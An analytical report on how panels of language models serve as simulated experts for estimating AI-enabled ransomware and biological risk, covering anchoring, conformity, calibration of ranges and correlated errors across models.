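Much of the shared error arose because Zou and Liu needed the effect of each feature with all the others held constant, but the models tended to answer with its overall association with the outcome. Larger homes have more bathrooms, for example, so the overall association between bathrooms and price includes part of the effect of size. Attack-step estimates can go wrong in a similar way. The chance of spreading to other machines should apply only to groups that have already mapped the network, so a panel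 that answers for all groups would give a figure that is too low.

Zou and Liu also tested whether the models could work out an answer that no text contains. They invented three problems based on known formulas, such as the one for pressure loss in a pipe, but left the formulas out of the problems. The small Google model they used correctly identified the direction of every real effect and gave zero for every irrelevant variable, but it misjudged the sizes of the effects. In a risk model, the panel has to estimate the size of the effect. The direction is rarely in doubt, since most people expect a more capable AI to help attackers.

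## Which biases do machine estimators show, and are they human ones?

Bias distorts a risk model more than random error does, because errors in the same direction compound. Comparisons of people and language models on the ransomware scenario suggest that the models' estimates may stay too close to a starting figure, shift too readily toward the group's, respond erratically to harder tasks, and be too cautious. People show most of these biases too, and some of the models' apparent biases come from how researchers asked the question.

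### Two starting points for the ransom

Anchoring is the pull that a number someone has just seen exerts on their next estimate. In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65. Psychologists express the strength of the effect as an index:

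anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. The index is 0 when the anchor has no influence and 1 when answers move one for one with it.

The ransom question looks like an extreme case. Four of the five panelists in each machine panel started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, instead of the intended $550,000, until Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question. These are the medians of the first-round answers:

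| Panel | Weakest AI | AI at the highest level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | $575,000 | $700,000 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, new wording | $575,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.7 |
| Human experts, original wording | $550,000 | $750,000 | 1.4 |

For the weakest AI, changing the starting point gives both models an index slightly above 1, higher than people usually reach with a random number. But Tversky and Kahneman's number carried no information, whereas the ransom baseline is the most important information the panelists have. An estimator who thinks a weak AI hardly affects ransoms should stay close to that baseline. The panelists made their mistake earlier, when they decided which figure was the baseline.

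The question's wording also gave the machines good reason to choose the lower figure. It specified the average ransom across all successful attacks, which is $165,000 if you count victims who pay nothing. The conflict between this wording and the workshop sheet comes up in the reasoning traces of all five GPT-5.1 panelists. The human experts' median was $550,000 even in the first round, before any discussion. The machines' reading fits the wording better, but the experts' reading fits the risk model, which counts the chance of payment separately.

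The problem here is mainly an ambiguous question, and people have trouble with those too. The difference is that eight of the ten machine panelists chose the same reading, so the panel's median did not show that a second one existed.

The last column of the table shows how much the estimates depend on the baseline. GPT-5.1's median rises by about a fifth whichever figure the panel starts from, as if the model were multiplying the baseline by a fixed factor. In that case, any error in the baseline carries over into the estimate. Claude Opus 4.1 more than tripled the low figure but less than doubled the high one, so its estimates may also reflect typical dollar amounts for large ransoms. As a result, its misreading was hard to spot at the highest level, where the original wording produced $575,000, which is closer to the human median than the $1 million it gave after the correction.

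The $550,000 baseline is uncertain. Murray and colleagues took a typical payment of $106,000 from a survey by the security company Sophos, assumed it was a median, and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. They also worry about anchoring among their human reviewers, since an expert who checks a finished baseline will probably stay closer to it than one who builds a model from scratch. However, one of the nine experts apparently overlooked the baseline for one risk factor and gave a figure only a third as large.

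### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same mistake?

The $165,000 figure is exactly 70 percent below $550,000, which matches the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues report for their own machine panel, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One misreading might explain both shortfalls, though the matching percentages alone don't establish this.

Their data don't support this. Sonnet's most likely value for the ransom is about $627,000 with the best AI of October 2025 and $625,000 with an AI that solves every task. To reach those values from $165,000, Sonnet would have had to estimate that AI nearly quadruples ransoms, but its written reasons attribute the size of a ransom mostly to the victim's finances, insurance and backups. Sonnet almost certainly started from the higher figure. The number of criminal groups is a likelier source of the shortfall, because Sonnet's most likely value for the strongest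 AI is 18, while the human experts' first-round answers averaged 52.

### Anchors that carry no information

Controlled experiments show that language models can also anchor on irrelevant numbers. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and reports that most of the models tested were at least as susceptible. Larger models were less susceptible than small ones, and models that reason before answering were the least susceptible. Numerical questions triggered less anchoring than other kinds, which is mildly reassuring for risk estimates. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the frontier.

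Results like these depend heavily on the test. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats the United Nations question with 10 and 65 as anchors, then varies both the question and the anchors, keeping the anchors 55 points apart, in case the models recognize the famous pair. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for discarding outliers, which gives 2,430 versions of one experiment. The purpose was to show that a researcher's choices among these options can lead to opposite conclusions about whether models anchor at all.

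A model's confidence also seems to affect anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models that are unsure of an answer follow an anchor even when their answer is right, while models that are confident but wrong resist it. Models are presumably unsure about attack-step questions. Researchers could test for anchoring on these questions by adding an irrelevant percentage to a briefing, such as the share of the target company's staff who work part-time, and changing it between runs. If the estimates changed with it, that would be anchoring in the strict sense, unlike the ransom case.

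### Giving way to the group

After the first round on the ransom question, the only Claude Opus 4.1 panelist that had interpreted the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. This closed three quarters of the gap between its estimate and the other four panelists' average of $174,000.

Moving toward the group can be reasonable. The Delphi method relies on it, and experts who each know something different should learn from one another. But the four low answers all came from the same reading of the question, so they amounted to one opinion. A compromise of $275,000 also doesn't make sense, because the answer is close to $550,000 if the question is about victims who pay and close to $165,000 if it is about all victims. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate.

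Psychologists have studied the pressure to conform since 1951, when Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer. The participants went along with the group 32 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a similar experiment with twelve language models and nine tasks. The six models that could usually solve the tasks alone conformed 10.4 percent of the time. This rate is lower than that of Asch's participants, but it covers tasks the models were good at. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, just as Asch's participants conformed more when the lines were closer in length. Zhu and coauthors had earlier tested models on 57 school and university subjects and found more conformity where a model's accuracy was lower.

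This makes sense, since you can learn more from others when you know less. It also suggests that the 10.4 percent is a poor guide to a risk study, where no panelist can check the answer. The older experiments in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found conformity in every model tested. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, changed by 22.6 percentage points when the model faced a group that earlier discussions had led it to trust.

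Conformity also depends on how far the group's answer is from the model's own. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the frontier models tested readily adopted a nearby answer but almost never a distant one. Ten other participants did not consistently influence them more than five did. The Opus panelist doesn't fit the pattern for distance, since the group's figure was less than a third of its own. One possible reason is that a Delphi prompt explicitly invites revision. Opus 4.1 is also an older model, and the conformity experiment used words rather than dollar amounts.

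The same paper warns that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its first answer. A Delphi study with many rounds might provide such steps, but two rounds allow little drift. The machine panel in the original ransomware study answered only once, so conformity between rounds cannot have affected the results for its nine scenarios.

Human experts also moved toward one another in the ransomware study. Lorenz and Fritz measured the spread of answers within each panel before and after the feedback. It fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. That is a drop of about 60 percent for Opus and 20 to 25 percent for the other two panels, although Lorenz and Fritz call the drops similar. GPT-5.1's answers were already so close before the feedback that they had little room to converge. On this evidence,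 strong conformity is a trait of Opus 4.1 rather than of language models in general.

### Lower estimates for harder tasks

If an AI can solve every task up to a given difficulty, raising that difficulty only adds to what it can do. Estimates of attackers' success should therefore never fall as that difficulty rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates sometimes fell, while the human experts' estimates of total risk rose at every step.

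Some of the falls are too small to mean much. Sonnet's most likely value for running malicious code drops from 61 percent with the AI of October 2025 to 60 percent with one that solves everything. This one-point fall is hardly larger than the differences in four other steps that the study held constant. Their values should be identical at the two levels, but the published figures differ by up to 0.6 percentage points, which can only come from the simulation and the way Murray and colleagues located the peak of each distribution. The low end of Sonnet's range for running malicious code also rose from 10 to 23 percent, while the high end barely changed, so its average estimate probably went up.

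Sonnet's estimate of the chance that a victim pays, by contrast, falls from about 34 to 30 percent, and neither end of the range rises. The drop may have a sensible explanation, since the hardest Cybench task has nothing to do with negotiating a ransom. Murray and colleagues suggest that Sonnet based its estimates on how relevant each task was to the attack step and did not account for the AI's ability to solve all the easier tasks too.

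Some of the human experts similarly pointed out in their workshop that the Gunicorn task might imply more uplift than some harder tasks, because it is closer to the web flaws these criminals use to break in. People who see all five tasks side by side can notice this and still avoid giving the harder task a lower number. One expert even gave all five tasks the same estimate.

Another possibility is that Sonnet's judgment of difficulty was more accurate than the official order, in which case a falling estimate could be a correction. The BountyBench ranking places two entries with the same title, about running code remotely through a file-writing flaw in the program MLflow, 31st and 45th. They may be different flaws, but the 14-place gap gives some reason to doubt the order.

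Machine panels that see several levels together give much smoother answers. On the ransom question, Lorenz and Fritz published the first-round estimates of ten panelists under two wordings, for five levels each. The estimate rises at all 80 steps from one level to the next, while the human median stays at $550,000 for the first two levels. The pilot's rerun, in which the models could also see their earlier answers, shows the same steady rise.

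Sonnet's unevenness therefore probably comes from answering about one task at a time, although the smoother panels also used other base models, which could explain the difference. Giving Sonnet all five tasks at once would show whether this is the cause. Meanwhile, an analyst has to choose between separate questions, which allow inconsistent estimates, and joint questions, which make the model more likely to raise its estimate a little at each level whether or not the new task justifies it.

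### Are language models too cautious?

Sonnet's estimates of extra risk were much lower than the human panel's, and GPT-5.1's were also low on most quantities. Claude Opus 4.1 was given the same briefing and personas as GPT-5.1, but its estimates for the highest capability level imply about 13 times as many attacks per year as the human medians do. Low estimates therefore can't be a general trait of language models.

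Lorenz and Fritz found a similar split outside computer security. They repeated a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the specialists' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the specialists', but Opus's had caught up with theirs, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Only Opus gives bolder estimates the further it has to extrapolate. The specialists' results were public before either model's training data ended, so they could have been in that data, but the models evidently didn't just repeat them.

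Whether the low estimates are a fault depends on whether the experts are right. Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware study, has argued that experts overrate what they can easily picture. A security specialist can picture an AI writing an attack program, but may find it harder to picture the weeks of waiting, failed logins and quarrels over money that keep a criminal group from using it. If Murray is right, a panel that gives lower estimates than the experts could be more accurate.

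Some of the human answers do look high. For the weakest AI in the study, the experts' first-round estimates averaged 22 criminal groups and 354 attempts per group, compared with baselines of 10 and 200, which would mean almost four times as many attacks. One or two people can strongly affect averages like these, and in the workshop the experts generally agreed that help with the easiest tasks would hardly help attackers get into a network. But AI at this level already existed by October 2025, when OpenAI's Codex had found the flaw that defines it. If the average were right, attacks of this kind should have become far more common once criminals had full use of such a system. Testing that would require good counts of attackers, which nobody has.

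The virologists who overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial are another example of experts expecting too much. Experts can also underestimate progress. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology forecast how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They expected one of the relevant AI capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, although a model already had it.

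The virologists overestimated how much people achieve with an AI, while the biosecurity specialists underestimated what an AI can do. In this kind of risk model, the question already specifies the AI's ability, so the virologists' error is more relevant, and it favors Murray's view. Still, a single laboratory trial with novices is weak evidence about professional criminals, and it gives no reason to prefer Sonnet's particular numbers. A model's estimates can be lower than the experts' because they account for the obstacles better, or only because of the cautionary lines in its prompt. Rerunning the panel without those lines would show how much they lower Sonnet's estimates.

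### What the written reasons leave out

One attraction of machine panels is that every estimate comes with a written reason, so an analyst should be able to catch a bias by reading. The patterns of reasoning that Lorenz and Fritz counted in the ransomware study and its rerun show how well that works. Several of them bear on the biases above:

| Share of rationales that... | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
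|---|---|---|---|
| mention the baseline | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| explain the change from an easier level | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| cite the panel's average or feedback | 1% | 46% | 50% |
| express real uncertainty | 66% | 95% | 31% |
| refer to the expert's own background | 0% | 19% | 10% |

The third row covers both rounds, but panelists have no feedback to cite in the first, so nearly every second-round rationale from the machines must mention the group. The human experts almost never mentioned it, although their answers converged too. Someone who read only the rationales would conclude that only the machines moved toward the group's answers.

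The other rows are equally unreliable guides. Claude Opus 4.1's ransom estimates rose at every level, but its rationales almost never included a reason for the change from one level to the next. They also contained expressions of uncertainty least often, though its extrapolations were the boldest. Almost every GPT-5.1 rationale contained a hedge, yet its panelists' answers were the closest together.

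The reasoning patterns explain very little of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explain. Reasoning may still matter, because the calculation accounts for the panel first. If all GPT-5.1 panelists reason the same way and arrive at low estimates, the calculation treats that as an effect of the panel, not of the reasoning.

The labels can miss a pattern, as the ransom case shows. Lorenz and Fritz had a twelfth pattern for arithmetic like that which turns $550,000 into $165,000, and the labeling model found no examples of it in Opus's rationales. Even the reasoning traces are incomplete. Three of the five panelists wrote out the $165,000 figure in their traces, but a fourth started at $175,000 without naming a baseline.

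The researchers looked at the traces because both panels' ransom estimates were well below the baseline, which made no sense for attackers with a better tool. They would have had no such reason to look if a misreading had moved an attack step from 66 to 72 percent.

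## Do the stated ranges reflect real uncertainty?

A misreading that shifts an estimate by six points does little harm if the range around the estimate allows for an error of that size. But the ranges that language models produce are too narrow where researchers can check them. Estimates from a panel of models are also closer to one another than people's estimates are, so a shared mistake can look like a well-supported answer.

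Suppose five estimators put the chance of getting into a network at 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 percent, each with a plausible range of ten points on either side. If the true rate is 55 percent, their average is off by 17 points and every range misses the true rate. An analyst who doesn't know the true rate can see that the estimates span four points and that each allows for an error of ten, but can't see how far off they are.

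### How often the ranges contain the answer

In the hidden-score test, the panelists' plausible ranges missed the true score in 20 to 61 percent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals, so no specific miss rate would count as a pass. But the frontier models' panel estimates were off by only about five points on average, so many of the ranges that missed must have been just a few points wide.

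Other studies ask for ranges with a fixed probability. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The models could search an archive of news articles, and their ranges should have contained the answer 90 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79 percent of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, about 62 percent. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were both base models for the ransomware scenario, reached 75 and 68 percent.

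The results were much worse when Hobor and colleagues asked for 95 percent ranges on population statistics. The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The models received no articles or briefing for those questions, and Qin and Andriushchenko found that background information generally helps. Ranges for attack steps may therefore be better than these figures suggest, since the estimators get a long briefing, although no briefing can include a measurement of the uplift.

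The width of a range carries some information, because in Qin and Andriushchenko's test all the models gave wider ranges where their estimates were further off, though they did not widen them enough. The ranges contained the answer about 86 percent of the time when a model searched the archive once, but 65 percent when it searched five times, presumably because the questions that took more searches were harder. The ranges also contained the answer less often when it was a large number. They did so more than 80 percent of the time for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent when it exceeded 100,000, as ransoms and recovery costs do.

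The probability that a model attaches to its range is less informative. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, older models on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the target was 90 percent, 59 percent when it was 95, and 64 percent when it was 99. Newer models widen their ranges when asked for more certainty, but Qin and Andriushchenko found that the share of ranges containing the answer falls further below the target as the target rises.

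This matters for the ransomware study because each estimator chose its own range and stated its confidence in it, and the simulation used that confidence without adjustment. For a normal distribution, a range of ten points to either side of the mean implies a standard deviation of 7.8 points at 80 percent confidence and 5.1 points at 95 percent. If such ranges actually contain the true value 60 percent of the time, the standard deviation should be 11.9 points.

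Letting human experts choose the bounds first is meant to reduce their overconfidence, but it may not help language models. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90 percent target, coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers could compare the two formats on questions with known answers.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, longer reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65 to 73 percent but made little difference to that of GPT-5.1.

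### Human ranges are uneven too

The nine human experts in the ransomware study also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. Murray and colleagues therefore calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, which is a strong one, with a mean of 0.38.

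The machine estimators were less consistent on average, for both probabilities and quantities. But this measure compares experts' answers with their colleagues' answers, not with the truth. The one Claude Opus 4.1 panelist that read the ransom question as intended gave an answer far from its group's, so a narrow range around that answer would have counted against it.

### Why the members of a machine panel agree

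Murray and colleagues found that their machine panel's answers varied less than the human panel's, and suggest that the personas may have been too similar. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much personas matter when they repeated the study with two base models. These are the average differences in percentage points:

| Comparison | First round | After the mediator's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same base model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
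| Same persona, different base models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The summary removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but almost none of the disagreement between base models, because neither panel received the other's answers. The second round therefore made each panel look much more certain, although it added no new information about ransomware.

The pilot's rerun replaced the security specialists with identical superforecasters, and the risk estimates shifted slightly, in different directions for the two models. A security background therefore doesn't reliably raise or lower a simulated expert's estimates.

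The reworded ransom question shows that agreement within a panel can be misleading. For the weakest AI, the first-round answers ranged from $550,000 to $575,000 with GPT-5.1 and from $560,000 to $580,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. For an AI at the highest capability level, they ranged from $650,000 to $750,000 with GPT-5.1 and from $900,000 to $1.4 million with Claude Opus 4.1. The two panels' ranges no longer overlapped, but someone who had run only GPT-5.1 would have seen five answers within $100,000 of one another.

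Survey researchers have found the same lack of variety when language models stand in for members of the public. The most careful test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone in Baltimore had answered them. The simulation ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71 with the real survey) but much worse by how much answers varied (0.31, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the real respondents). The average variance was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 in the survey.

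Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real person in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's. The models gave roughly the typical answer for each profile, whereas real people with the same profile differ. Asking a model again added little of this variation, since its repeated answers varied only 12 percent as much as the human answers did after accounting for the profiles.

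If risk panels work the same way, a simulated compliance officer gives the typical compliance officer's answer. Two real compliance officers might disagree because one once dealt with a ransomware attack, and a short biography leaves that out. More detail may help somewhat. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), adding interview material to the prompt could make some models' answers more varied, but the answers still varied much less than human answers at every temperature setting. Raising the temperature to 1.0, as Murray and colleagues did, is therefore unlikely to make the answers vary as much as real experts' answers.

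The evidence on counts comes from *Beyond Averages* (2026), which describes simulated shoppers choosing instant noodles under 12 promotions. The simulated shoppers reproduced people's average preferences reasonably well, but not the variability in how much people bought or the unusually large purchases. In a risk model, those large purchases correspond to very high estimates of the number of attackers and attempts, which raise the expected loss.

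The success rate of an attack under stated assumptions has one right value, so well-informed experts should more or less agree on it, whereas people answering an opinion survey can reasonably differ. Low variety in risk estimates would be a good sign if it came from knowledge, but when the estimates from one base model cluster around one figure and those from another cluster around a different figure, they can't both be right.

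### Uncertainty about more capable AI

Estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task should be less certain than estimates for existing systems, since nobody has seen criminals use such an AI. The human experts' answers followed this pattern, with their distribution of total losses having longer tails as the AI improved, even after Murray and colleagues adjusted for the distribution's larger scale. The machine panel's distribution showed no clear trend, and its uncertainty was lowest for the best AI of October 2025, even lower than for the baseline.

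The adjustment matters because the spread of losses grows with their size. If every simulated loss doubles, the distance between the lowest and the highest also doubles, even though the estimator is no less sure in relative terms. The machine panels' unadjusted distributions did widen as the AI improved in nearly all of the nine scenarios, and an analyst could easily mistake this for growing caution.

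Lorenz and Fritz got somewhat better results with their own panels, whose members disagreed more the further they had to extrapolate, both for ransomware and for melting ice sheets. They conclude that the spread of estimates within a panel indicates where uncertainty is largest but not how large it is.

### How much are five personas worth?

Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel, but errors that the estimators share don't cancel. If each of n estimates has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of the average is

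σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent estimates, gives the formula already applied to Zou and Liu's results, with m as the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 5 estimators are worth | 50 estimators are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

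If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between personas, five personas provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. Adding personas hardly changes this, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25.

Under the same assumption, the spread within a panel is a poor guide to the error of its average. If each panelist's error had a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the answers within the panel would be only about 4.5 points (10 × √0.2), while that of the average's error would be 9.2 points.

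The differences between personas and base models give a rough idea of r for attack steps. Suppose a panelist's error consists of one part from the base model and another from the persona, and the parts are independent. Two personas on the same base model then differ only in the persona part, while the same persona on two base models differs in both. The first difference is half as large as the second (2.4 and 4.8 points), so the persona part accounts for about a quarter of the variance:

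r ≈ 1 − (2.4 / 4.8)² = 0.75

After the mediator's summary, the same calculation gives r = 1 − (0.5 / 4.4)² ≈ 0.99, so the five panelists provide barely more independent information than one. These estimates of r are rough because they rest on two base models. They are also probably too low, since a mistake that both models make would raise the true r without affecting either difference.

Correlations measured on other questions are similarly high, both in Zou and Liu's tests and in other work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

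Spiro's figures probably overstate how much the models share misjudgments, because he scored each forecast against an outcome of 0 or 1. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70 percent chance, their errors are identical whether or not it happens, so the correlation is 1. An attack-step estimate is of a rate rather than a single outcome, so its error doesn't include this randomness.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using questions with definite answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In another test, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fit jobs. The errors of two typical models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65.

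Human experts are not independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. At 0.2, the nine experts in the ransomware study would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. But they read the same briefing and discussed their answers in a workshop, so their errors may be more closely related. At 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 1.8. A human panel probably still contains more independent judgment than a panel of models, but much less than its size suggests.

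### Can the ranges be repaired?

Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. The first-round spread requires no new answers, but it helps little with GPT-5.1, whose answers were already very close together before the panelists saw any feedback.

Running a second base model is more useful. Both reruns of the ransomware study together cost less than $90. Comparing them shows that the number of criminal groups needs more work, because the two models' answers for the strongest AI differed more than sixfold. In the simulation, an analyst could randomly pick a base model and then one of its personas, so that a model with more personas doesn't get more weight.

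When two base models give answers that are far apart, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models do too, even when they come from different companies. An analyst who picks the two best models available may therefore get less variety than expected.

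Another remedy, called conformal prediction, is to widen the ranges by an amount learned from questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues measure how far each known answer lies outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer lies inside, and sort these distances from smallest to largest. With n known answers and a target of 90 percent of answers falling inside the ranges, they take the distance at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and widen every new range by that amount at each end. With 19 known answers, this is the 18th smallest distance. If it is 12 points, a range of 62 to 84 percent becomes 50 to 96 percent. The method brought all the main models in the study close to their targets.

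Hobor and colleagues also got close to the intended coverage, but they had to make the ranges much wider. They multiply the original width by a factor, typically between 2 and 5, and extend the new range by that amount on each side of the best guess. They call this a two- to fivefold expansion, but their formula makes the full range 4 to 10 times as wide. For a best guess of 72 percent with a range of 62 to 84, even a factor of 2 would give 28 to 100 percent after cutting off impossible values. If the baseline were 60 percent, that range would include the possibility that AI makes the attackers less successful.

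Attack-step estimates probably don't need that much widening, since they start from a researched baseline. But nobody can calculate the right amount, because conformal prediction works only if the new questions resemble ones with known answers, and attack steps have no known answers. Hidden benchmark scores are a poor substitute because the panel can estimate them fairly well by ranking familiar AI systems. Hobor and colleagues also recommend at least 15 known answers for each combination of model and subject, and the formula needs 19 for a strict 95 percent guarantee. The method may be most useful here for setting a minimum width, because a range that is too narrow for easier questions is almost certainly too narrow for attack steps.

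Epstein and colleagues also propose asking a model the same question many times and taking the most extreme bounds. They suggest that each answer reflects only a random part of the possibilities, so these bounds should recover the full range. This works only if the answers vary between runs, but Zou and Liu found that repeated answers share nearly all their error.

For the eight scenarios without a human panel, an analyst could apply the human experts' spread from the ransomware scenario to similar risk factors. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that experts would disagree about espionage or invoice fraud as much as they do about ransomware. The analyst would have to do this for all the main risk factors, because Murray and colleagues found that each contributes a similar amount to the uncertainty of the total.

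The simplest remedy is to round the final result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted for exact figures, which are reasonable in a calculation but suggest false precision in a published table. The most likely values it gave for the best AI of October 2025 imply a 10.3 percent chance of a complete attack. Rounding each step to the nearest 5 percent before multiplying would lower this to 9.6 percent, so it is better to round only at the end.

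The estimated 10.3 percent chance of a complete attack is more precise than the gap between base models justifies. If another model's estimates were 4.4 points higher at each of the five estimated steps, the chance would be about 14 percent, and if they were 4.4 points lower, it would be about 7 percent. It would be more honest to report roughly 10 percent, and perhaps anywhere from 7 to 14, though even that range leaves out any error that the models share.

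## What is known about biology?

Researchers know very little about how well language models estimate biological risk. No published study appears to have compared estimates from a panel of language models with those of biosecurity experts or with laboratory measurements. Human experts' estimates are better documented. Dozens of experts have made forecasts about AI and epidemics, and a 2025 laboratory trial made it possible to check one set of those forecasts.

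### Machine estimates so far

SaferAI, the organization behind the ransomware study, ran four tests of its machine estimator before relying on it, all in computer security. The researchers checked whether it could predict a Cybench task's solve time from a description, whether its estimates rose with task difficulty, whether they moved in the right direction when attackers became more skilled or defenders more careful, and whether they resembled human estimates. Murray and colleagues believe the method would also suit biological weapons, but say this still needs testing. They also expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and computer security, which would make machine estimators more attractive in biology but also harder to check. Lorenz and Fritz didn't test their panels on biological risk either.

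The closest work to using a language model as an expert on biological risk is a weekend hackathon project. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, had Claude turn a US biodefense plan into chains of events leading from sources of risk to harms. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, merged events that meant the same thing. It was then used in place of an expert to give a low, middle and high estimate of each event's probability. Many of the chains concern natural outbreaks, farm diseases or overloaded hospitals and have nothing to do with AI. Marx advises against basing decisions on the estimates and compared none of them with human estimates, so the project shows that the procedure runs but not that its output is good.

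*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use a simulated expert. For each step of a plan written by a language model, a program finds the 20 most similar steps in its data and uses them to predict the chance of success. It then multiplies the chances together and scales the result by how often people attempt mass murder, using FBI data. The ransomware model uses similar multiplication, but MOCET's estimates come from text similarity, so they provide little evidence of how well a panel of language models would do.

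GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk of bioterrorism into six quantities. These include the number of people with the resources and the intent, their technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The human estimates draw on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. A panel of language models could estimate the same quantities in minutes, but it would have less evidence to draw on than in the ransomware study.

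The benchmarks are part of the problem. Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks that AI systems have not yet saturated and that consist of a few substantial tasks, but well-known biology benchmarks consist largely of short questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks are no longer informative, although some hard ones still separate stronger systems from weaker ones. If nearly every current system can solve a task, an estimator learns almost nothing from being told that the attackers' AI can solve it.

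The baseline risk is also hard to estimate. Ransomware groups attack thousands of times a year, but biological attacks are so rare that the record mostly sets an upper limit on how likely they are. Even 50 years without a given kind of epidemic would only make yearly chances above about 6 percent implausible.

### What experts said about epidemics

In the largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone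 wrong. The median respondent did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

Like the ransomware study, the survey asked people to estimate real harm from a test result. Two details suggest that they found this very hard.

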